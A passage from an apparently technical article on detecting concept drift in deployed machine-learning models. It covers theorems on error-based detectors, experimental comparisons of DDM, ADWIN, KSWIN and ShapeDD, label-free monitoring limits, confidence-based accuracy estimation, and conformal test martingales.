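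Real streams are very unlikely to contain a message in the thirtieth decimal, and He and colleagues doubt that such constructions explain why conditional independence tests so often go wrong in practice. They blame errors in estimating how the variables depend on the input. Such errors can cause false alarms. Suppose a test treats all payments between €100 and €200 as alike. Fraud is 2% in the lower half of that band and 4% in the upper half, and neither figure changes. If the payments go from an even split to 20% in the lower half and 80% in the upper, fraud in the whole band rises from 3% to 3.6%. With enough data, the test will wrongly report a changed rule. Narrower bands would reduce the bias but would leave fewer payments in each.

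### Why the error of the best model can mislead

Many detectors avoid the problem by training a model and watching its error, assuming that the error changes if and only if the rule does. Both parts of this assumption can fail, even with the simplest models. Suppose there are four equally common inputs and the team can choose between only two classifiers, one that always answers 1 and one that always answers 0.

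| | Correct labels of the four inputs | Error of "always 1" | Error of "always 0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 25% | 75% |
| After | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 25% | 75% |

The rule has changed for half of the inputs, but "always 1" is still the better classifier and is still wrong a quarter of the time. A detector that monitors only its error rate will therefore miss the change. If the team had recorded which input each error came from, it would have noticed the change quickly, because the errors now occur on the third input instead of the fourth.

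Now suppose there are just two inputs, one always labelled 1 and the other always labelled 0. The stream contains only the input labelled 1 during its first half and only the input labelled 0 during its second. The error of the classifier "always 1" therefore rises from 0 to 100%, and the team should switch classifiers, although the rule never changed.

Hinder and colleagues prove that every family of classifiers with limited flexibility has both problems. They measure flexibility by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size, d, of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For the two constant classifiers, d is 1, because they can give one input either label but can't give two inputs different labels. For classifiers that split a plane with a straight line, d is 3.

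The theorem covers any family of two-class classifiers with a finite d:

- On any set of more than 4(d + 1) inputs, there is a stream whose rule changes while the best classifier in the family and its error stay the same.
- If the family contains more than 2^d classifiers, there is a set of at most d + 1 inputs and a stream on them whose rule stays the same while the best classifier changes.

Both parts of the theorem hold even if the labels contain no noise. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For the two constant classifiers, the first part would require more than eight inputs and the second would require more than two classifiers, but the examples above show both problems with four inputs and two classifiers.

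The proof of the first part is a counting argument. With m inputs there are 2^m possible rules. A family of VC dimension d can produce at most (em/d)^d different labellings of those inputs, where e is about 2.718, and the number of errors is a whole number from 0 to m. For straight lines and 17 inputs, there are 131,072 rules but at most about 65,800 combinations of labelling and error count. Each rule's best line gives one such combination, so at least two rules must share the same one. If a stream switches from one of these rules to the other, real drift occurs, but the best line's error doesn't change.

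The second part uses d inputs that the family can label in every possible way, plus one more on which its members disagree. By the definition of d, the family can't label all d + 1 inputs in every possible way, so some rule for labeling them matches none of its classifiers. Suppose that rule holds throughout the stream. The first half contains only the original d inputs, and some classifier gets them all right. The second half contains only the added input, which a different classifier gets right, but no classifier is right in both halves.

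Hinder and colleagues also prove that, for a model family that can approximate every continuous function, the best model under squared-error loss changes if and only if there is real drift. But a finite sample can't reliably identify the best model in such a family without further assumptions. A more restricted family can be learned from less data, but it brings back the two problems.

The theorem shows that troublesome streams exist, not that they are common. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition under which watching the error does work. If the lowest error any model in the family can achieve is the same before and after the change, and the training method finds nearly the best model given enough data, then the old model's error rises exactly when retraining would help. The condition fails if, for example, the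 labels become noisier. The error then rises, but a new model would do no better than the old one.

### How often detectors get it wrong

To see how serious these problems are in practice, Hinder and colleagues ran experiments on seven synthetic datasets and three real ones (electricity prices, forest types and Nebraska weather). They first removed any unknown drift from the real data by reordering it. Then they created real drift by switching labels and virtual drift by dividing the inputs with random decision trees, so they knew exactly what had changed and when.

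In one experiment, they trained models on 200 points and left them fixed, then tested them on 200 points from before a change and 200 from after it. Most of the detectors hardly ever raised an alarm, which is not too surprising, since 200 labels are few by the standards of the previous section. Of the three that raised alarms more often, ADWIN and EDDM had very high false-alarm rates.

A more realistic experiment used models that kept learning from the stream and restarted from scratch after an alarm. Each stream had six blocks of 250 points. The inputs changed at every boundary between blocks except the first, and the rule changed only between the third and fourth blocks. An alarm counted as correct if it came in the first half of the fourth block. The researchers ran each combination 200 times and calculated an F1 score, which is 1 if a detector finds every real drift and raises no other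 alarms, and 0 if it finds none. The table gives some of the results.

| Learner and detector | F1, electricity | F1, weather | F1, SEA | F1, STAGGER | Half-blocks without drift that had alarms (electricity, out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several nearest-neighbour models, DDM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 5.38 |
| Several decision trees, HDDM | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| One set of decision rules, ADWIN | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 1.03 |
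| One set of decision rules, KSWIN | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| ShapeDD | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

All rows but the last show detectors that monitor a model's error, and some of these do well on some datasets. KSWIN, which compares recent errors with older ones, scored 0.73 on the electricity data with few false alarms, and both it and HDDM were almost perfect on STAGGER, an easy synthetic dataset. On SEA, another synthetic dataset, the same two combinations raised hardly any alarms. A team that chose KSWIN for its results on STAGGER would not have known to expect this.

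False alarms were the main reason for the low scores elsewhere. They arose partly because the combinations of models ran several detectors, any of which could raise an alarm. They may also have arisen because the models were still learning, so their error could change even when the data did not.

ShapeDD looks for changes in the data and ignores the model's error. It measures the distance between two adjacent sliding windows and searches for the characteristic rise and fall as a change passes through them. It can't tell real drift from virtual drift, and Hinder and colleagues calculate that a perfect detector of this type would score only 0.33. ShapeDD's higher scores therefore don't show that it recognised real drift. It missed many of the purely virtual changes, and the one real drift was easier to spot because the inputs changed at the same moment. Its strength is that it rarely raised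 an alarm when nothing had changed.

The third experiment measured the harm done by false alarms. Hinder and colleagues took streams of 1,000 points without drift and reset three kinds of model at fixed intervals, from every 25 points to every 1,000. Accuracy fell steadily as resets became more frequent, and nearly all the models needed about 200 points after a reset to regain their usual accuracy. In the previous experiment, DDM raised alarms for the nearest-neighbour models in nearly ten of the twelve half-blocks of the electricity stream, or about one for every 150 points. A model reset that often would spend most of its time recovering. The 200-point figure applies to small models on simple tasks, and larger models may need far more data to recover.

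### Assumptions that make real drift testable

Shah and Peters's theorem applies to tests that must be valid for all continuous distributions. A team that can rule some of them out is in a better position. If the inputs take only a few values, the team can test each group of identical inputs separately, as with the toy filter. This exception technically covers everything a computer stores, because stored numbers have finitely many digits, but testing separately helps only if the same values recur often.

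A team can also assume that similar inputs have similar distributions of labels or arrival times. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (2020) expresses this as a limit on how fast a distribution may change as the input changes, which excludes rules that depend on an input's thirtieth decimal. The team can then shuffle arrival times among payments that are merely similar, a method that *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes. The limit has to come from knowledge of the subject, because the data alone can't confirm it.

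Shah and Peters propose a test that relies on good predictions instead. For each labelled payment, the team uses the input to predict the label and, separately, the arrival time. It then multiplies the two prediction errors and averages the products over all payments. If the rule is constant, the average should be close to zero, provided both predictions are close enough to the true expected values. With a million payments, the product of the two mean squared gaps between the predictions and those values must be well below one in a million, so it is enough for each gap to be well below one in a thousand. The test can still miss real drift. In the example with four inputs, one label goes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so their contributions cancel and the average is zero. Versions that give different inputs different weights can detect such changes if the weights are well chosen.

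Lee and colleagues suggest reweighting the old data to match the new mix of inputs. In the toy filter, when the share of odd payments rises from 10% to 30%, the team gives each old odd payment a weight of 3 and each old ordinary payment a weight of 0.78. The filter's error on the reweighted old data is 7.4%. If its error on new data is also 7.4%, the new mix is enough to explain the rise. If the mix hasn't changed, all the weights are 1 and the old data still give 3.8%, so an error of 7.4% on new data must come from a changed rule. The full method compares whole distributions of inputs and labels, because changes in the rule can cancel out in the error rate. The weights are the method's weak point. *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) describes the difficulty of regions that are common in one sample and nearly empty in the other, where a handful of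 old payments would have to represent thousands of new ones.

Hinder and colleagues recommend a two-step procedure. The first step is to run a detector for drift in general, which can find the times at which something changed, because any real drift also changes the joint distribution of inputs and labels. *Suitability of Different Metric Choices for Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2022) compares ways of measuring the distance between two windows for this step. The second step is to test whether the rule changed at each of those times, by applying a conditional independence test suited to the data to the labelled examples from before and after. This step is still subject to Shah and Peters's theorem, so it needs one of the assumptions above. However, the team has to run this difficult test only at a few candidate times, with clean samples from either side.

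### Does the kind of drift matter?

A team that wants to know only whether its model has become less accurate can ignore most of this. In the example with two inputs, the error did rise from 0 to 100%, so an alarm would be false only in the sense that the rule hadn't changed. In the example with four inputs, the detector missed a real change that did not reduce overall accuracy. In their survey, Hinder and colleagues accept watching the error as a reasonable way to keep a model accurate, and object to it mainly as a way to monitor a system for changes of any kind. If the model monitors a water network, for instance, a new pattern may indicate a leak, and the operator needs to know about it even if the model still predicts well. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) also suggests that the two goals differ, because in its experiments, measures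 of how well a detector finds drift seemed more closely related to one another than to the classifier's accuracy.

The error rate can also stay constant while the errors shift to different people. If the fraud filter starts catching a scam in one country and stops catching an equally common one in another, the total number of errors stays the same, but different customers lose money.

The kind of drift matters most after the alarm, when the team has to decide what to do with its old data. If only the mix of payments has changed, last month's labels are still correct. As Lee and colleagues point out, the team can reweight that month's data to match the new mix and retrain without waiting a month for new labels. If the rule has changed, some of the old labels reflect the old rule, and a model trained on them will repeat the mistakes that set off the alarm.

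Even when only the inputs have changed, the value of old data depends on the model. In their 2022 paper on decision boundaries, Hinder and colleagues give the example of a square divided into four quarters, in which diagonally opposite quarters have the same label. At first, all the data come from the left half, and a horizontal line separates the labels perfectly. Later, all the data come from the right half, where the same line works only if the classifier swaps the labels above and below it. A linear model trained on both halves would do badly on each, so a team using one should discard the old data, even though the labels are still correct. A decision tree can represent all four quarters, so a team using one can safely keep all the data. In the paper's experiments, when only the inputs changed, decision trees and nearest-neighbour models improved the most from training on old and new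 data together, while perceptrons, linear support vector machines and naive Bayes classifiers did not improve.

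## Monitoring without outcomes: image classifiers and a stock-ranking model

The previous section's tests for a changed rule all need labelled examples from after the change, and these may arrive late or never. Many teams therefore monitor the inputs and the model's scores, which are available immediately, and hope to infer from them whether the model has become less accurate. A short proof shows that such monitoring has a limit.

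### Why inputs alone cannot reveal a changed rule

Suppose fraud among ordinary payments rises from 2% to 6% while the mix of payments stays the same, as in the last row of the toy filter's table. Everything a label-free monitor can compute, such as the share of odd payments or the filter's average confidence, depends only on the inputs, so the change doesn't affect its distribution. A monitor that raised an alarm on 5% of days before the change will continue to do so at the same rate.

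A similar argument gives a bound for changes that do affect the inputs. Let A be the set of all data on which the monitor raises an alarm, and let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of the data it reads before and after the change. The probability of a false alarm is P₀(A) and the probability of a miss is 1 − P₁(A), so

false alarm + miss = 1 − (P₁(A) − P₀(A)) ≥ 1 − TV(P₀, P₁)

where TV is the total variation distance. The inequality holds because A is an event, and no event's probability differs by more than TV.

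P₀ and P₁ describe all the data the monitor reads, whether one payment or a year of payments. When the share of odd payments rises from 10% to 30%, the distance for a single payment is 0.2, so the two error probabilities add up to at least 80%. For a batch of 100 payments, the distance is about 0.99, and the sum can be as low as about 1%. If the mix of payments has not changed, the distance is zero for any batch size, so more data do not help.

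Replacing the inputs with model scores cannot increase the distance, because any alarm rule based on the scores still picks out a set of inputs. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) states the bound for such monitors and compares it with experiments on photographs and stocks.

### The same photographs with different labels

The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Sanderink trained a network that classified 93.9% of the clean test images correctly, and a second model that predicted the network's loss on each image. Loss is a measure of error that grows as the network assigns a lower probability to the correct class. The average predicted loss over a batch is a pooled uncertainty score that can be computed without labels.

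The first experiment used 95 batches of 10,000 images. Each batch had one of 19 types of corruption at one of five strengths. A batch counted as broken if the network's true loss on it was more than twice the loss on clean images, and 78 of the 95 were broken. The pooled score separated broken batches from the rest with an AUROC of 0.955. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen broken batch scores higher than a randomly chosen intact one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

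In the second experiment, Sanderink kept 10,000 clean images fixed and shuffled their labels in 95 ways. The true loss varied from 0.46 to 16.3, but the pooled score was identical every time, so its AUROC was exactly 0.500. Seven other label-free methods, including one that measures disagreement between two models, had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on corrupted images and 0.500 on shuffled labels.

Sanderink notes that the 0.500 is mathematically guaranteed, so the second experiment mainly confirms that none of these methods uses labels. It also shows that a good result on corrupted images is little evidence that a method will detect real drift. A team that chose its monitor by testing on blurred and noisy photographs would see a nearly perfect score but have no protection against a changed rule.

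### A model that ranks shares

Markets are a harder test because nobody controls what changes. Sanderink's second model ranks up to 100 American companies connected to AI by the predicted performance of their shares over the next 20 trading days, relative to a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. Each share's label arrives after those 20 days. The quality of a day's ranking is the correlation between the predicted and actual orders. The median correlation was 0.09 up to the end of 2023 and 0.017 over the following 14 months.

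As with the photographs, another model predicts how far each share will end up from its predicted rank. These predictions had some success for individual shares, but their daily average was a poor guide to whether the ranking as a whole would fail. Its AUROC for identifying days with a negative correlation was about 0.55 over 1,865 trading days and 0.75 over the last 84. Sanderink attributes the higher figure to a shift in the inputs at the same time, which a team cannot count on.

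Part of the difficulty is that share prices move together. If N scores each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their mean is

σ² × (1/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1 between scores, for example, the mean of 84 scores is only as precise as the mean of nine independent ones. However many shares were added, it could never be more precise than the mean of ten. The 10,000 photographs in a batch had little in common except the corruption, so their average was far more stable.

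Sanderink's remedy is to measure the correlation between the predicted order and the returns after five of the 20 trading days, rather than waiting for the full outcome. The monitor smooths these early correlations and feeds them into a CUSUM, the running total of evidence described earlier. It detected lasting breaks in ranking quality with an AUROC of 0.796. Among 21 breaks without a visible shift in the inputs beforehand, it detected ten, compared with five for a monitor that waited the full 20 days. On the breaks that both detected, the early monitor was typically 25 trading days faster.

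The scores of 0.55 and 0.796 are not directly comparable, because one is for single bad days and the other for lasting breaks. A fairer comparison tests how well both kinds of monitor can tell whether the ranking worked in the latest period with known outcomes. Pooled uncertainty scored 0.526 on this test, and an index built mainly from past outcomes scored 0.721. Even this test favours the index, because ranking quality changes slowly and the index includes recent ranking quality. The index scored only 0.523 at identifying bad days as they happened.

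The study is also narrow. It covers one type of model and one list of shares, which Sanderink compiled with hindsight, and all the trading is simulated. Knowing the outcomes does not remove the delay bound either. Sanderink estimates that, with so few shares, it would take about 722 trading days to detect a fall of 0.028 in the average correlation. One reason is that results on neighbouring days are similar; if they were independent, the estimate would be about 60 days.

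### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The proof does not rule out monitoring without outcomes if a team is willing to assume something about how errors relate to inputs. The simplest assumption is that a model's confidence means the same thing after deployment as it did before.

Saurabh Garg and colleagues introduced a well-known method of this kind, average thresholded confidence, in 2022. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of a labelled validation set. The team finds the confidence level that 10% of the validation examples fall below, say 0.7. In deployment, it estimates the error rate as the share of new inputs with confidence below 0.7, so if 18% fall below, the estimate is 18%.

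The threshold corrects for some overconfidence. In Sanderink's experiment with corrupted photographs, the method's estimates of accuracy were off by about six percentage points on average. Using the network's average confidence as the estimate gave an error of 23 points, because the network was overconfident. A version of the method for the stock-ranking model did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.474.

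Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method can work in general. Old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs determine the accuracy of every possible classifier only if they also determine the new rule. In the toy filter, suppose the share of odd payments rises from 10% to 30%. If the fraud rates stay the same, the filter's error rises from 3.8% to 7.4%. If the fraud rate among odd payments also rises to 98%, the error falls to 2.0%. The inputs are identical in both cases, so a label-free method must give the same estimate for both. A change in the inputs therefore does not show whether the model has become worse.

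Assuming that the rule stays fixed removes the ambiguity only for familiar kinds of payment. If customers start paying with a new digital wallet, the old data don't show how often those payments are fraudulent.

### Learning where the model makes mistakes

A second model can learn to predict a model's errors, even when the model's own confidence is a poor guide to them. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) combines this idea with Podkopaev and Ramdas's two-bound monitor for harmful change.

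The second model only has to give higher scores to the cases with larger errors, even if the scores themselves are inaccurate. The team uses labelled data to choose two thresholds, one that defines a large error and one above which the second model flags a case. It picks the pair that catches the most large errors while keeping false flags below a limit, such as a fifth of all flags. In deployment, the monitor counts the cases that the second model flags.

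Suppose that, on the labelled data, 10% of predictions have large errors. The second model flags 10% of predictions, of which four fifths have large errors, so false flags make up 2% of all predictions. In deployment, the share of flagged predictions rises to 25%. If false flags still make up at most 2% of all predictions, at least 23% must have large errors. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the limit is 15% and the monitor raises an alarm. (The full method also allows for sampling error.)

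The alarm's reliability depends on the assumption that false flags do not, on average since monitoring began, become a larger share of all predictions. This assumption can easily fail. If a fifth of the flags are still false when the flagged share reaches 25%, false flags make up 5% of predictions, and only 20% of predictions are correctly flagged as having large errors. That would still justify the alarm, but a smaller rise might not. If the second model has learned to flag foreign payments and a holiday season brings many genuine ones, the alarm could be entirely false.

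Amoukou and colleagues tested the assumption with data on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. They removed most examples of certain groups from the training data, then gradually let those groups return. The second models explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but they flagged between 40% and 90% of the large errors. The proportion of false flags was nearly always below 25%, although it sometimes reached 40%. The conditions were favourable because the new errors were concentrated in groups that the second models could identify.

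The false-alarm guarantee also doesn't limit how often the monitor misses drift. If fraud rises among payments that the second model considers safe, the number of flags stays the same, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

### Disagreement among plausible models

Another approach is to look for inputs where the training data left some doubt about the right prediction. Many models can fit the same training data about equally well. They mostly agree on familiar inputs but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, and when two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

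Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor called D3M on this principle. The last layer of its network produces a probability distribution over class scores for each input, instead of a single set of scores. Averaging over that distribution gives the model's ordinary prediction, and random draws from it give alternatives. The monitor works as follows:

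1. Take a batch of inputs from before deployment that the model did not train on.
2. Draw many sets of alternative predictions for the batch, and record the highest share of inputs on which any set differs from the ordinary predictions.
3. Repeat this for many batches to find the normal range of that figure.
4. In deployment, calculate the same figure for a batch of new inputs, and raise an alarm if it exceeds 90% of the recorded values.

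If nothing has changed, the monitor raises a false alarm on about one batch in ten. It doesn't need the training data after deployment, which matters if the data are medical records that a hospital may not keep on every device.

The table shows how often D3M and Detectron detected three shifts that made a model less accurate. Detectron is an earlier method that also measures disagreement, but it needs the training data and has to train new models during deployment.

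| Shift | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 10 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 24% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10.1, a later imitation of the CIFAR-10 test set | 40% | 74% | 37% | 83% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 89% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

Detecting a shift from 50 unlabelled inputs is impressive, given that a detector that monitors errors may need hundreds of labels. But D3M's results were unstable, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. On the heart-disease data, its detection rate was lower with 20 inputs (25%) than with 10, and it varied widely between repeated runs.

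Since all three shifts were harmful, these tests do not show whether D3M ignores harmless ones. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained models on hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to data with more and more patients from other age groups, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change.

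The method assumes that the model goes wrong where its alternatives disagree. If the correct answers for familiar inputs change, all the alternatives will confidently give the same outdated answer. D3M's alternatives also agree more than the principle suggests, because they differ only in the last layer. To increase disagreement, Nguyen and colleagues flatten the predicted probabilities and draw class labels from them at random. The disagreement therefore partly measures low confidence, and it shares some of the weaknesses of using confidence as a drift signal.

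### Replaying a change on old labelled data

The methods so far use only the inputs the model receives. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) adds information about how a company's software produced those inputs. Its main example is a model that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel.

Suppose many customers suddenly appear to have stopped listening. They may really have stopped, in which case more of them will cancel. Or the software may have failed to match customers to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, so the model's inputs are wrong even though the customers have not changed. The inputs can look the same in both cases, but the effects on accuracy differ.

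Leest and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the model's performance from old labelled data. The first reweights the old customers to match the current mix, which assumes that the mix of customers has changed. The second moves the old feature values towards the current ones and keeps the labels unchanged, which assumes that the way the features are recorded has changed. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and here measures how well the model identifies customers who cancel.

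| What actually changed | Assuming no change | New weights | Moved values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right. When it was wrong, the estimate was worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

Their solution is to reproduce both kinds of change on the old data. For example, the team might learn from software logs that 60% of current customers have no recorded age. It deletes the ages of old customers at random until the same share is missing, then fills the gaps exactly as the live system does. Next, it reweights the old customers to match the current ones, using only features that the fault did not affect, such as country. Finally, it runs the model on this altered data and compares the predictions with the known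 labels.

The team can use the same procedure to estimate how much a repair would help, by running the test again without the fault and comparing the results. In one week of a simulated deployment, a failed match affected many customers, but repairing it would hardly have helped. A less noticeable fault in the payment data did more damage.

In experiments with missing data on the streaming service, the method's estimates of accuracy were off by 3.0 percentage points on average. Reweighting alone was off by 4.9 points, and assuming no change was off by 13.5. The method was not the best in every test. Leest and colleagues also simulated the faults and specified for the method which ones were present. When they left some faults unidentified, the estimates got worse.

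Even with perfect logs, the method assumes that customers who match on the unaffected features still behave as they used to. This may be why it failed in the eighth week of the simulated deployment. The proportion of customers who cancelled nearly doubled from the week before and the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not reflect the drop. Leest and colleagues do not know the cause. Since labels took 37 days to arrive, a team relying on the estimate would not have discovered the problem for more than a month.

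### Correcting many guesses with a few labels

A small number of true labels can replace these assumptions, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues mentioned earlier, which uses them to correct another model's guesses. Its estimate of the error rate is

η × G(unchecked) + T(checked) − η × G(checked)

T is the share of predictions that differ from the true labels, and G is the share that differ from the guessed labels. The weight η (eta) determines how much the estimate relies on the guesses, and when it is zero, the estimate uses only the true labels.

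Suppose a payment company checks 100 random payments in a day and has a model guess the labels of another 10,000. Based on the guessed labels, the filter is wrong on 5% of the unchecked payments and on 6 of the 100 checked ones. Based on the true labels, it is wrong on 8 of the checked payments. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 5% + (8% − 6%) = 7%.

The correction works because both groups are random samples of the same traffic, so the two G terms have the same expected value and cancel out. But bad guesses add noise. With n checked and N unchecked payments, the variance of the estimate is

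η² × q(1 − q)/N + (p(1 − p) + η² × q(1 − q) − 2ηγ)/n

where p is the true error rate, q is the error rate according to the guesses, and γ is the covariance between true and guessed errors, which is larger when the guesses identify the right payments.

Say p is 8%, q is 6%, and 5% of payments are errors according to both the true label and the guess. The estimate then has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the 100 true labels alone. Without guesses, it would take about 183 true labels to be as precise. If the guessed errors were unrelated to the true ones, the standard error would rise to 3.6 points, about what 56 true labels would give on their own. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust η as they go, using past data to estimate how informative the guesses are, since the best value is zero when the guesses are useless.

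They tested the method on an image classifier whose inputs gradually became noisier, with one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error since the start exceeded the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at around step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at around step 800. A monitor that used no labels did not raise an alarm during the test. In a similar experiment with a language model that answered questions, the error exceeded the limit at step 280. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only true labels did so at about step 530.

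These gains are smaller than one might expect from the arithmetic for a single day. One reason is that an estimate made of three terms can take more extreme values than a simple error rate, so the monitor needs wider safety margins to keep its false-alarm guarantee. That guarantee was also fairly loose in the main experiments, which allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Better guesses led to earlier alarms in the question-answering experiment, where the average alarm came at step 509 with guesses from a small language model and at step 450 with guesses from GPT-4.1.

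### What a modest label budget buys

Even without guesses, a few labels a day can reveal a change that no amount of unlabelled data would. In the toy filter's harmful real drift, for example, the error rate rises from 3.8% to 7.4% while the inputs stay the same. Suppose the company checks random payments on the day they arrive and accepts one false alarm every 1,000 days. By Lorden's formula, which is conservative here, a CUSUM designed for this change would take about 66 days to detect it with 10 labels a day, 8 days with 100 and one day with 1,000.

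The sample has to be random. The investigators' phone calls are not, because they cover only the payments with the highest scores, so they reveal little about fraud that the filter scores low. The company would have to use some of those calls to check payments that look ordinary, and would probably catch fewer frauds that day. Random checks are also less useful if people act on the model's predictions before the outcome is known, because those actions can change the labels.

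Checking a small random sample of predictions is of little use when errors are very rare. If a model is wrong once in 10,000 predictions and its error rate doubles, 100 random checks a day will find an error about every 50 days instead of every 100.

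## Shifts that leave the monitored statistic unchanged: handwritten letters in place of digits

The monitors described so far reduce each data point to a few numbers, such as an error, a confidence level or a flag, and raise an alarm when the distribution of those numbers changes. They therefore miss any change in the data that leaves that distribution the same. The previous section showed that label-free monitors miss changes in the rule for this reason. A monitor can also miss a complete change in the inputs. In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) replaced a stream of handwritten digits with handwritten letters, and the monitor did not respond.

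### Betting on ranks

The monitor was a conformal test martingale, which tests whether a stream is exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the data is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, while a stream whose distribution changes partway through generally is not. The test works like this:

1. Give each new data point a score for how typical it looks, such as the classifier's confidence in its prediction.
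2. Rank the score among all the scores so far. The p-value is the share of scores that are lower, with ties broken at random. If 30 of 1,000 scores are lower, it is about 0.03.
3. Start with €1 and, after each point, multiply the money by 1 + ε(p − ½), where p is the p-value and ε is a stake such as −1 or 1.
4. Raise an alarm when the money reaches €20.

If the stream is exchangeable, the newest point is equally likely to have any rank, so the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The multiplier averages 1, so the bets are fair. As with the gambler in the section on error rates, the probability of ever reaching €20 is at most 5%. After a change, the new points may look less typical and get lower p-values. With a stake of −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4, so nine such points in a row would turn €1 into at least €20.

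Since the team doesn't know whether p-values will fall or rise, *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) divides the money among three bettors with stakes of −1, 0 and 1. Before each bet, it redistributes a small part of the total equally among them, so that none runs out. In a test on wine-quality data, the winnings began to rise sharply soon after the change and reached about 10^70. The paper suggests retraining the model when the winnings pass a threshold.

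The p-values become less extreme as the new points join the pool. If 1,000 ordinary points are followed by 1,000 points that all have lower scores, the p-values are close to 0 just after the change, but by the end they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5.

*Betting on Moments* (2026) notes that betting on the full data, rather than on ranks, gives no power at all. A bet that paid out whenever the next payment was for €50, for example, would be profitable in an unchanging stream where nearly every payment is for €50, so it would not be a fair bet for every exchangeable stream. Ranks avoid this problem because they are uniform whatever the distribution of payments.

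The 5% limit covers an unlimited period, so it is loose for a short one. In a simulation in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), the probability of reaching €20 within 200 observations was about 2.5%. A team that planned to stop after 200 could use a lower threshold, but its false-alarm probability would exceed 5% if it then kept monitoring at that threshold. The limit also depends on the scores being exchangeable when the data are. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) questions this assumption for models that keep adapting during deployment, since the changing model also produces the scores.

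### A large shift that does no harm

*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) looks for changes that keep the p-values uniform. In its example, a forecaster predicts a number Y from a number X. The two follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ½, so the best prediction of Y for a given X is X/2. The score is the probability density of the actual Y given X, which is highest when the prediction is exactly right. Because the score depends on the actual Y, this monitor needs labels.

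After 10,000 points, the means moved from (0, 0) to (2, 2). Y then averaged 1 higher than predicted, the p-values stopped being uniform, and the winnings ended above 10^255. In another simulation, the means moved to (20, 10). The old and new points formed two completely separate clusters, but the p-values stayed uniform and the winnings shrank.

The second shift is ten times as large in X, but it leaves the prediction errors unchanged. Y is higher by 10 on average, and so is X/2. The same happens whenever

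change in mean of Y = ρ × (σ_Y / σ_X) × change in mean of X

where ρ is the correlation and σ_X and σ_Y are the standard deviations, provided these stay the same. The means can move any distance along the line that this equation describes without affecting the p-values.

In the terminology used here, the move to (20, 10) is purely virtual drift. The forecaster's prediction intervals stayed as reliable and as narrow as before, so a team that wants alarms only for harmful drift would not want one here. Hallberg Szabadváry concludes that the martingale tests only for shifts that disturb both its p-values and the guarantees on the predictions. This is reassuring only because the score included the label. It also helped that the forecaster used the true rule at every value of X. A model trained on values of X near 0 might predict badly near 20, but its errors would then change and the monitor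 could respond.

### Letters with the same confidence as digits

In the experiment with letters, Hallberg Szabadváry trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it classified 92.6% of them correctly. The score was the classifier's confidence in its most probable digit and did not include the label. The letters came from EMNIST, a similar collection that includes the alphabet.

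When letters replaced digits without this matching, the classifier's confidence changed and the winnings grew exponentially. Hallberg Szabadváry then replaced each digit in the test stream with a letter chosen at random from the five whose confidence scores were closest to the digit's. The pictures of letters were unaltered, but their scores had almost the same distribution as the digits' scores. The winnings were indistinguishable from those on a stream of real digits, even though the classifier was now labeling pictures of letters as digits.

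This doesn't show that such shifts are common. The unselected letters were easy to detect, and *Conformal Blindness* suggests that perfectly hidden shifts may be rare or even impossible for the scores people use in practice. An adversary who can compute the scores is a greater worry. A gang that could query a copy of the fraud filter could choose its payments so that the overall distribution of scores stayed normal.

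The martingale's p-values depend on the data only through the scores. If the scores are independent and have the same distribution as before, their ranks are still uniform and the bets are still fair. Other monitors that use only the scores, such as a histogram or a CUSUM, would fail for the same reason. Each picture has 784 pixels but its score is a single number, so a great many different pictures share any given score, and the monitor does not respond to changes in the relative proportions of pictures with the same score.

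### How much of a shift a score can reveal

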